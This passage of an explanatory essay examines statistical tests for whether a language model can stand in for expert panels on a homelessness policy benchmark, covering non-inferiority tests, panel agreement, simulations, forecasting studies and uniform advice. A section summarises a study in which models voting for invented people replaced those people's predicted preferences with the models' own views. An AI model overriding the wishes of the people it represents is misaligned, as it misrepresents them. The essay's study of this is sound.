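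To show that a model is good enough, researchers have to start by assuming that it is unacceptably worse than an expert, and then check whether the data rule that out.

### How much worse is acceptable

A non-inferiority margin is the largest shortfall that the model's users would accept. A charity might accept a model that agrees with experts up to 10 percentage points less often than experts agree with one another. The model is non-inferior if the whole confidence interval for the difference, model-expert agreement minus inter-expert agreement, lies above −10 points. Equivalence is stricter, because the interval must also lie below +10 points.

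These invented results use the same variation between scenarios as the earlier sample-size table. A "no" in the last two columns means only that the data have not shown that the answer is yes.

| Scenarios | Model's lead (points) | 95% interval | Significant difference | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −37 to 37 | No | No | No |
| 140 | −2 | −12 to 8 | No | No | No |
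| 280 | −2 | −9 to 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 280 | 8 | 1 to 15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1,100 | −5 | −9 to −1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The result in the top row is worthless, even though the model's agreement rate exactly matches the experts'. The model in the bottom row is definitely worse than the experts, but by too little to matter to the charity.

Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests when a new treatment has some other advantage, such as a lower price or fewer side effects. In 1993, Rogers, Howard and Vessey set out equivalence testing for psychologists, which uses two one-sided tests to rule out both a large shortfall and a large excess.

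In 1976, the statistician George Williams proposed a statistic for judging whether a new rater could replace a member of a panel. It divides the new rater's average agreement with the panel by the panel members' average agreement with one another. A result above 1 means that the new rater agrees with the members more than they agree with one another. For first choices, GPT-4.1 would score 1.1 in Johannesburg and 2.5 in South Bend, where low agreement among the experts inflates the ratio.

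Researchers must choose the margin before they see the results, because almost any model can pass if the margin is wide enough. Dorm and Vesterbacka set their decision rules before seeing their results.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a non-inferiority test for researchers who want a model to replace people who label data, known as annotators. On a policy benchmark that compares first choices, it would work like this:

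1. Leave one expert out of the panel.
2. In each scenario, find the share of the remaining experts who chose the same option as the left-out expert, and the share who chose the same option as the model.
3. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as the expert's, and give the expert a point if theirs is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
4. Divide each total by the number of scenarios to get a rate for the model and a rate for the expert.
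5. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the expert's rate minus a cost allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
6. Repeat this for every expert and correct the p-values for multiple tests.
7. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of experts against whom the model passed. The model passes overall if this is at least half.

Suppose a housing researcher, a shelter manager and the model choose permanent flats, while a lawyer chooses rent vouchers. With the lawyer left out, the model agrees with both remaining experts and the lawyer agrees with neither, so only the model gets a point. With the researcher left out, the model and the researcher each agree with the manager but not the lawyer, so both get a point. With the manager left out, the model and the manager both get a point for the same reason.

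Over 60 invented scenarios, the totals might look like this.

| Expert left out | Only the model gets a point | Only the expert gets a point | Both get a point | Model's rate | Expert's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 10 | 11 | 39 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Manager | 7 | 9 | 44 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Lawyer | 17 | 10 | 33 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

With an allowance of 0.2, a paired t-test gives p-values of 0.010 for the researcher, 0.008 for the manager and less than 0.001 for the lawyer. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins, sets thresholds of 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. All three p-values are below their thresholds, so the winning rate is 100%. With an allowance of 0.1, the p-values rise to 0.14, 0.16 and 0.007, so the model beats only the lawyer and fails the test with a winning rate of one third.

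Calderon and colleagues call the model's average rate, here 0.83, the average advantage probability, and they recommend it for comparing models. It is the chance that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen expert. The 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds because nearly two-thirds of the comparisons are ties. Ties also raise the experts' rates, which average 0.81.

### Choosing the allowance

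An allowance of 0.2 means that the share of scenarios in which the expert is the closer match to the rest of the panel can exceed the model's share by up to 20 percentage points. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for trusted experts, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students and 0.1 for crowd workers. Experts get the largest allowance because replacing them saves the most money. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models on ten datasets, almost every model passed above 0.3 and almost all failed below 0.05.

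They also advise a smaller allowance when annotators agree less, and advise considering how serious mistakes would be. For policy, both are reasons to use less than the 0.2 they suggest for experts. Experts on homelessness often disagree, and a consultant's fee is tiny compared with the €24 million at stake in the Barcelona scenario.

The earlier example, in which experts split 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% between four options, shows how lenient an allowance of 0.2 can be. With a panel of three such experts, a model that picked options at random would trail a typical expert by only about 16 percentage points. This is within the allowance, so the random model would pass if researchers added enough scenarios, probably more than a thousand. It would fail if the allowance were 0.1.

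The test needs at least three annotators because, with two, it only shows whether the model is closer to one person or the other. The t-test needs at least 30 items. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items were usually enough with an allowance of 0.2, while 100 to 150 were typically needed with an allowance of 0.1. With the 0.1 allowance, even the best model did not pass on three of their ten datasets.

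Results also depended on what people were judging. In one dataset, experts assessed replies to questions from LGBT teenagers on ten qualities. All six models, none of them current, did well on sensitivity. Only one or two models passed the test for each of five other qualities, and none passed for the remaining four, which tended to need more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A policy benchmark should likewise test decisions about emergency shelter separately from decisions about long-term housing, because a good average could hide a failure on either.

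### The best possible answer is the most popular one

Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets a perfect average advantage probability of 1 by always giving the panel's majority answer. If the left-out expert agrees with the majority, the model and the expert tie. If the expert disagrees, the majority's option has at least as many supporters on the full panel as the expert's option. Leaving out the expert removes one supporter from the expert's option, so the model matches more of the remaining experts. When experts give ratings and the test measures squared error, the best answer is the panel's average rating.

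With three experts, a model can get a perfect score without always giving the majority answer. Suppose the model copied the lawyer in every scenario. It would tie with the lawyer whenever the lawyer was left out. If the researcher was left out instead, the model would always match at least the lawyer. The researcher could match both remaining experts only if all three agreed, in which case the model would match both too. The same applies to the third expert, so the model would never lose a comparison, even if the lawyer usually disagreed with the other two.

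With a panel of three, a model can lose only when at least two experts choose the same option and the model picks one that no expert chose. A larger panel makes the test harder because the majority has more influence over the score.

A model can also pass the test by always giving a common answer. In one dataset, people gave the top score 89% of the time on one question, and a model that always gave that score would have passed. The equivalent on homelessness would be a model that always recommends permanent housing. To prevent this, Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives scenarios less weight when their majority answer is more common.

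### One trusted expert, or a view that deserves more weight

A charity with only one expert can use a different version of the test, in which it recruits less experienced people, such as junior caseworkers, and compares how often the model and each recruit match the expert. This would have suited the first version of the homelessness benchmark, which had one expert per city. It would have shown whether GPT-4.1 was a better substitute for the expert than a junior colleague was. Weak recruits can make the model look good, however. Calderon and colleagues say that the test cannot fully prevent this, and they urge researchers to describe the recruits and publish their answers.

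For subjective questions, they suggest three ways to protect minority opinions: giving extra weight to scenarios in which one person raises a concern, giving extra weight to particular people, or changing the rule that scores agreement. A homelessness panel might give double weight to a member who has slept rough. The model would then gain more by matching that person, and beating them would count for more in the winning rate. Someone still has to decide who gets extra weight and how much, and that decision could determine whether the model passes.

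### Swapping one answer at a time

The alternative annotator test assumes that the same people judge many of the same items. Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test for cases where different people judge different items, which is common when experts are busy. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, and it works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of scenarios, allowing repeats, and draw three experts' answers for each.
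2. Calculate the alpha of this all-human panel.
3. Replace one of the three answers in each scenario with the model's and calculate alpha again.
4. Add a margin to the second figure and subtract the first.
5. Repeat this many times. The model passes if the result is above zero in about 95% of the repeats.

For panels of three, the margin is:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel)

The mixed panel's alpha can fall by 0.02 if the experts' alpha is 0.80, and by 0.06, to 0.34, if the experts' alpha is 0.40. The model's agreement with the experts can be lower than 0.34, because one of the three pairs in the mixed panel is a pair of experts. If the model chooses each type of policy as often as the experts do, a panel alpha of 0.34 means the model's agreement with an expert is about 0.31, compared with 0.40 between two experts.

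Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets each, covering text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 cases. The total rose to 95 when each model could use whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, although some of that increase may be luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method.

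Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on how persuasive an argument was. The level of agreement among people did not predict these results by itself. Their alpha was 0.38 on moral judgements and 0.31 on persuasiveness, but adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to the panel raised alpha to 0.45 on moral judgements and lowered it to 0.06 on persuasiveness. A charity therefore can't assume that a model that passes on moral dilemmas will also pass on housing policy.

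About 100 items were often enough. In simulations with known correct answers, a model that made fewer errors than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Models that made more errors than the people passed less than 5% of the time. Results were similar on an image-recognition dataset with known answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Policy dilemmas have no answer key, so nobody can check the test this way on them.

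Passing the test supports replacing one member of a three-person panel with the model, but not replacing all three with repeated runs of it, because two of the three answers in every mixed panel still come from people.

### When being better counts as failing

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, test whether a model can blend into a group of people. They call this a Statistical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation. They replace each person in turn with the model and compare the alpha of the changed panels with that of the original. The model passes only if alpha rises or falls by no more than the margin.

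The model passed the test on film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact result doesn't prove that the model's answers differ from people's, just as a non-significant difference doesn't prove that they are the same.

An equivalence test can reject a model for agreeing with experts too well, which makes sense only for users who want the model to reflect experts' disagreements. It also requires a much larger benchmark. In simulations of an equivalence version of the AltRA-Test, a model with the same error rate as the people passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

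Omar and colleagues ran all three tests on the same answers from 11 models to questions about whether chatbot conversations were safe.

| Test | What the model must show | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative annotator test, allowance 0.1 | It is not much worse than at least half of the individual annotators | 9 of 11 |
| AltRA-Test | It does not lower the panel's alpha by more than the margin | 4 of 11 |
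| Statistical Turing Test | It does not lower or raise the panel's alpha by more than the margin | 2 of 11 |

The alternative annotator test is not always the most lenient. On a dataset about irony, none of the 11 models passed it, while nine passed the AltRA-Test. Across nine datasets, the two tests gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. They measure agreement differently and use different margins, so a claim that a model passed a replacement test is informative only if it names the test and the margin.

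### Could the homelessness benchmark support a test?

The rankings that Le Coz and colleagues collected don't meet the requirements.

| Recommended minimum | City scenarios | Universal scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts per scenario | 2 | 6, of whom the published comparison includes 3 |
| 50 to 100 scenarios | 10 per city | 10 |
| Chance-corrected agreement of 0.2 | 0.33 in Barcelona and Johannesburg, −0.07 in South Bend | 0.11 |

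The minimum level of agreement comes from Omar and colleagues. When people barely agree, the AltRA-Test's margin becomes so wide that a model can pass by answering at random. In their simulations, a random model never passed when people's alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6 to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62 to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. A pass in South Bend would therefore be almost no evidence that a model can stand in for an expert, however many scenarios the experts ranked.

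Calderon and colleagues describe a workaround for small samples: joining annotators who judged different items and treating them as one person. Joining one expert from each city would create two composite experts with 30 scenarios each, which is just enough for the t-test but one fewer expert than the method requires. Each composite would also combine three people with different outlooks, each of whom knows a different city and judged a third of the scenarios. Calderon and colleagues prefer collecting more annotations.

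A new benchmark could meet the requirements with a reasonable amount of expert time. For the alternative annotator test, three experts could each rank 100 scenarios, which would mean reading about 22,000 words. For the AltRA-Test, 15 experts could each rank 20 scenarios, which gives three rankings for each of 100 scenarios. The second design is more realistic for busy people and includes more points of view. With either design, a pass applies only to the people who took part, because both tests calculate their uncertainty from the variation between scenarios.

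### Models that ignore a minority

A model is more likely to pass either non-inferiority test if it agrees with most of the panel. Suppose a panel has eight housing officials who favour permanent flats and two people who have been homeless and put safety first. A model that always sides with the officials can pass without reflecting the views of the other two. Omar and colleagues simulated panels of ten with a majority and a minority. Models that followed the majority passed at high rates, sometimes even when they made more errors than the people did, while models that faithfully followed a small minority rarely passed.

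Their group-wise variant runs the AltRA-Test separately within each group, using only that group's answers. A model may then have to pass in every group, or only in those that matter most for the decision. They tried this on the chatbot-safety data, in which 123 people judged every conversation. They divided those people into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Of the four models that passed with everyone together, only Gemma 3 12B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx participants, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed there and in two other groups.

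These failures were narrow, and failing a non-inferiority test doesn't prove that a model serves a group badly. Requiring a model to pass in all 13 groups also gives an adequate model 13 chances to fail by bad luck. The result is better treated as a reason to collect more answers from Latinx participants than as a finding of bias.

For homelessness, the natural groups would be officials, frontline staff and people who have been homeless. Each group needs at least three rankings per scenario, so 100 scenarios would take 900 rankings, or 45 people who rank 20 scenarios each. Researchers can't avoid collecting this many rankings by looking for unusual ones in a mixed panel, because a single dissenting ranking may be a minority view or a mistake. They have to decide in advance which groups matter and recruit enough people from each.

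## What agreement with experts says about good policy

A model that passes a replacement test makes choices much like those of the experts on the panel. Its agreement score is weak evidence that it judges well or that it represents the people the policy affects. The score also doesn't show whether the model judges as experts do, because two judges can have the same score and very different priorities.

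### The same score with different priorities

Suppose a charity compares a model and a new colleague with its senior expert on 20 scenarios, and each scores 50% by matching the expert's first choice in ten. In the other ten, the colleague is sometimes more cautious than the expert and sometimes more ambitious, while the model always picks the option that does most for immediate safety. Over a year of grants, the colleague's differences would roughly cancel out, but the model's would steadily move money from training and community projects to shelters.

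Le Coz and colleagues compared the human capabilities attached to the first choices of experts and GPT-4.1. The experts often chose policies that restore practical reason, such as skills training and a say in how services are run, or policies that restore affiliation, such as peer support. GPT-4.1 more often chose policies that protect life, bodily health and bodily integrity.

One South Bend scenario concerns people who live in their vehicles. The expert's first choice was grants to help them move into stable rooms, while GPT-4.1 preferred a supervised car park. A charity could reasonably want either, because the car park reduces danger straight away but leaves people living in their cars.

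The Johannesburg scenario about an open-air drug scene, which appears only in the first version of the paper, fits the pattern less well. GPT-4.1 wrote that its choice, a supervised site for drug use, "saves most lives", and that the expert's choice, a surge in policing, "risks rights for limited gain". But the policing option is tagged with bodily integrity, one of the capabilities that GPT-4.1 is supposed to favour. GPT-4.1 and the expert both chose a kind of physical safety, but disagreed about how to achieve it and perhaps about whose safety mattered most. The tags are too broad to show this disagreement.

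There are other reasons to treat the pattern as provisional. GPT-4.1 assigned the tags, following a prompt to identify the capabilities before ranking the options. The comparison also lacks a human baseline. Experts can differ in their priorities too, so researchers should compare the experts' capability profiles with one another before calling a difference typical of the model.

A simple test can show whether disagreements between a model and an expert lean one way. Before anyone ranks the options, researchers label which ones put immediate safety first. They then count how often the model chose such an option when the expert didn't, and the reverse. Without a lean, the two counts should be about equal. If there were ten such disagreements and the model chose the safety option in nine, the chance of a split at least that uneven without a lean would be about 2%. Running the same test on pairs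 of experts would show whether people lean as strongly.

### The Barcelona simulation

A consistent difference in priorities doesn't show whose choices are better. To explore this question, Le Coz and colleagues took three scenarios in which the expert and GPT-4.1 had made different first choices, including the one about the €24 million grant. They simulated both policies for each scenario in an existing agent-based model of Barcelona, in which many simple computer characters, called agents, follow rules.

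Each run had 80 agents and covered 1,450 simulated hours, about two months. Every agent has 14 needs, such as food, sleep, friendship and self-esteem. Its satisfaction with each is scored from 0 to 1 and falls over time. Each hour, the agent chooses from 11 actions, such as going to hospital, begging or visiting a reception centre, and takes the one that does most for the needs it has neglected. A table sets how much each action satisfies each need.

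To add a policy to the simulation, the researchers gave its description to another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which made small changes to the table. They then compared ten runs using the changed table with ten using the original. Both sets of policies improved safety and self-esteem, with slightly larger gains from GPT-4.1's choices. The expert's choices also reduced belonging in two of the three scenarios, while GPT-4.1's did not.

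These tests compared each policy with no policy, so they cannot show that one policy did better than the other. The figures below use the published averages to compare the policies directly. Each is average satisfaction under GPT-4.1's choice minus average satisfaction under the expert's.

| Scenario | Physical needs | Safety | Belonging | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.057 | 0.011 |
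| 3 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.005 |

In the simulation, GPT-4.1's choice did better than the other policy in scenarios 1 and 5, by more than random variation between runs would explain. In scenario 3, the two policies were practically tied.

This bears on the real Barcelona only if the changed tables represent the policies well. The prompt instructed DeepSeek-R1 to work out which needs each policy improves and to make at least two to four changes, so the model could not represent a policy as having no effect. The prompt also limited each change to about 0.03, so a €24 million building programme and a leaflet campaign would have had effects of similar size.

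The simulation also cannot represent having a home. None of the 11 actions is living in a flat, and in the original table for homeless agents, only sleeping on the street satisfies the need for sleep. The simulation can therefore represent a policy that gives people permanent flats only as a small improvement to something else, such as a visit to a reception centre. The agents also start out almost fully satisfied with their safety, which here includes employment and financial security, scoring about 0.96 out of 1 without any policy.

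Running the simulation ten times cannot correct these problems. The repeats show how much the results vary by chance, but all ten appear to use the same translation of the policy into numbers. If DeepSeek-R1 misjudged what rent vouchers do, every run repeats the mistake. In a better test, several models and people who have run such programmes would each translate the policies separately. As it stands, the simulation gives little reason to think that GPT-4.1 chose better than the expert.

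### How well experts and models predict results

Randomised trials give better evidence because they measure what a policy did to real people. Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* compared the results of seven large trials with more than 9,000 forecasts by 863 people, mostly economics faculty and doctoral students. The trials included cash transfers in Kenya, wage subsidies in Jordan and vaccination in Sweden, and gave 161 pairs of policies to compare. Individual forecasters picked the more effective policy 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average forecast of ten people was right 82% of the time, and the average forecast of 30 people was right 86% of the time.

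By these figures, an agreement score would rank a model that shares the experts' mistakes above one that makes none. A model that always picked the better policy would match a typical forecaster only 65% of the time, because that is how often forecasters are right. A model that always sided with the majority would match a typical forecaster more often, because it would also agree with most forecasters on the pairs that most of them got wrong.

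Specialist knowledge may improve predictions less than benchmark designers would expect. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters tended to overestimate effects, though their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field made no difference, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. An expert on homelessness in Johannesburg may know things about the city that general forecasters don't, such as which landlords refuse vouchers, but researchers should test whether that knowledge improves predictions before relying on it.

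Current models are good at the same task. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the outcome varies between people. Forecasting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082.

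Five of the six models also estimated their uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and these models' ranges contained it 75 to 83% of the time. No people forecast the same studies, so the results don't show whether the models beat experts. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, which may have made them easier to predict.

An earlier study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4 with human forecasters. GPT-4 simulated Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and its predictions were at least as accurate as the human forecasters'. But survey experiments measure what people answer after reading something, which is probably easier to predict than whether a tenant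 will still be in a flat two years later.

Simulated people were much less reliable in two field trials of ways to raise COVID-19 vaccination. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) had models predict whether each participant would get vaccinated. In the Swedish trial, which Otis also used, a payment of about $24 raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants Batistoni and colleagues set aside for testing. Four open models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

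Training the models on a pilot sample from the same trial made their vaccination rates realistic. But the data did not show that their estimates of the treatments' effects were more accurate than assuming no effect. GPT-4o's estimate of the payment's effect, 4.2 points, was close to the trial's result, though the published result may have been in its training data.

Batistoni and colleagues used older and smaller models than Vivalt, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Still, their result fits what Gong and colleagues found for public opinion, where asking a model for a direct estimate worked better than having it role-play individuals one at a time. A charity that wants to know what a voucher scheme would achieve should probably ask a model for a forecast and a range rather than have it role-play tenants.

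A policy benchmark could borrow this approach by basing some scenarios on policies from recent trials whose results the model cannot have seen. Experts and models would rank the options as usual and also forecast a stated outcome, such as how many people are housed after two years. The benchmark could then report forecast accuracy as well as agreement with experts.

Forecasts settle only the factual part of a choice. If a trial showed that vouchers house more people but co-operative flats leave fewer residents lonely, a charity choosing between them would still have to decide how much each result matters.

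### Whose views the model shares

People who live with a policy may weigh its results differently from the experts who recommend it. US federal rulemaking has produced a large record of such differences, because agencies must publish most proposed rules, invite comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026 by companies, labour unions, advocacy groups, individuals and others.

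Five models, none of them current, were tested on 558 sets of proposals and comments. Each was prompted to recommend changes to the proposed rule. Other models then split its answer and the real comments into separate claims and paired claims that addressed the same point. The agreement rate is the share of those pairs in which the model's claim and the commenter's took the same position. It was 43 to 66% for the models, compared with 75% between two human commenters.

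| Model | Agreed most with | Agreed least with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Government bodies (68%) | Labour unions (38%) |
| GPT-5 mini | Government bodies (65%) | Labour unions (48%) |
| GPT-5 | Industry (68%) | Labour unions (61%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government bodies (47%) | Labour unions (26%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government bodies (68%) | Expert organisations (40%) |

How well a model scores depends on whom it is compared with. GPT-4o mini agrees with government bodies at a rate fairly close to the human rate of 75%, but it disagrees with unions more often than not. The St. Louis study of housing decisions found a similar contrast between lay people and official scoring systems. A benchmark with a panel made up only of officials would not have shown the models' disagreement with unions.

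This disagreement may not be unique to models. Spangher and colleagues write that other commenters also agree with unions less than with any other group. Their published figures put advocacy groups last, at 71%, but leave out groups with fewer than ten comparisons. The agreement rates also cover only the 21 to 33% of the models' claims that addressed a point a commenter had made.

The models' omissions may matter more than which side they took. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. In the homelessness study, by contrast, GPT-4.1 seemed to put physical safety ahead of everything else. The two studies used different models and tasks, and choosing from four options is easier than thinking of an objection unprompted. A charity should not assume that a priority found in one benchmark will carry over to other work.

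Asking the models to write as particular groups, including unions, did little to fix the problem. The GPT models' agreement with real union comments changed by only a few points, and the Llama models' by 10 to 18 points. Giving GPT-5 facts drawn from comments on other rules did more to make its claims resemble real ones than assigning it a role. This suggests that assigning roles did little because the models lacked information about what unions want.

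A model that tries to act in people's interests may also replace their views with its own. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, four older models voted on behalf of 100 invented Americans. When the models predicted how each person would vote, 59% of the votes supported more immigration. When they judged what would be best for that person in the long run, 92% did, in line with the models' own default position. Support for limiting carbon emissions, which experts agree on, rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

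The second change is not clear evidence of better judgement. The models' default position on every such topic already matched the experts', so they would have cast the same votes whether they were moving towards their own view or the experts'. A model that agrees with experts on settled questions may therefore still represent people unfairly on contested ones, which are common in homelessness policy.

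The experts in the homelessness study are practitioners or scholars who work closely with local non-profits. Neither GPT-4.1's agreement with them nor their agreement with one another can show whether people who sleep rough would want what the model recommends. Finding out would require asking people who have been homeless to rank the same scenarios.

### What expert agreement is still good for

A charity can use agreement with experts to catch odd advice. If a model's first choice is one that every expert puts last, the model has probably made a mistake, such as misreading the budget or using a fact about another city. GPT-4.1 did well by this standard in South Bend, where it usually chose an option that at least one expert had ranked first.

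The screen needs a reasonably large panel, because a minority view can look eccentric when nobody on the panel holds it. If 10% of experts would choose a community land trust, a panel of two will include no supporters 81% of the time, and a panel of ten will include none 35% of the time.

Agreement with a large panel is also some evidence of accuracy. Suppose a model picks the better of two policies 65% of the time, like Otis's individual forecasters, and a panel of 30 does so 86% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, a policy they both choose is the better one 92% of the time. When they disagree, the panel is right 77% of the time. Models and experts read much of the same research, so some of their mistakes will coincide and the 92% is too high. Disagreement with 30 experts would still be a good reason to recheck the model's advice.

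A charity can also use disagreements to decide which scenarios to examine more closely. If a model matches the panel's majority in 25 scenarios out of 40, staff can focus on why it differs in the other 15. In the South Bend case, they could ask how soon the grants would get people out of their vehicles. If it would take a few weeks, the case for the car park is weak, but if it would take two years, the charity may want both. The model has then been useful even if staff reject its first choice.

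### One model in place of many experts

If hundreds of charities replace their experts with the same model, they may lose the variety that different experts supply, though little may change when a single charity does so. Crowds forecast much better than individuals because of that variety. When Otis's forecasters compared the Swedish payment with a vaccine information campaign, individuals were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while groups of ten were right 95% of the time. People overestimated or underestimated the payment's effect for different reasons, and many of those errors cancelled out in the average.

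Asking one model ten times does not have this effect. Vivalt found that repeated forecasts from the same model had an average correlation of about 0.97. When Vivalt repeated the request, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by an average of 0.011 standard deviations, but they missed the real result by an average of 0.098. Most of the error was therefore the same each time, so averaging the answers would not remove it.

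Asking several models may help, though probably less than asking several people, because the models in the homelessness study agreed with one another far more often than the experts did.

In rulemaking comments, GPT-5 mini offered a narrower range of advice than people did. About 60% of its claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's. It opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% for people, and it almost never argued from experience. Spangher and colleagues warn that a tool that summarised 100,000 comments in this way would give an agency only a typical lawyer's view.

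A benchmark can reward this narrowing. In the earlier example with flats and vouchers, a model that always recommended flats beat the inter-expert baseline, although only half of experts would choose flats. If 100 charities each consulted a different expert, about 50 would fund flats, about 30 would fund vouchers, and the rest would try something else. If they consulted the model instead, all 100 would fund flats. No charity would find out whether vouchers worked better, and if landlords stopped selling flats, every programme would stall at the same time.

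Uniform advice has benefits too. If flats are the best choice, the model's advice would keep 50 charities from choosing something worse. Some of the variety among experts is also just error. Variety is most useful when nobody knows which policy works and the charities share their results. Much of homelessness policy is that uncertain, although charities often share their results poorly.

The evidence for this worry is indirect, because none of these studies followed organisations that had adopted the same model. A foundation that funds many charities could check by comparing the projects those charities propose before and after they start using a model. If the proposals become less varied, the foundation could reserve part of its budget for well-argued proposals that the model ranked second or third.
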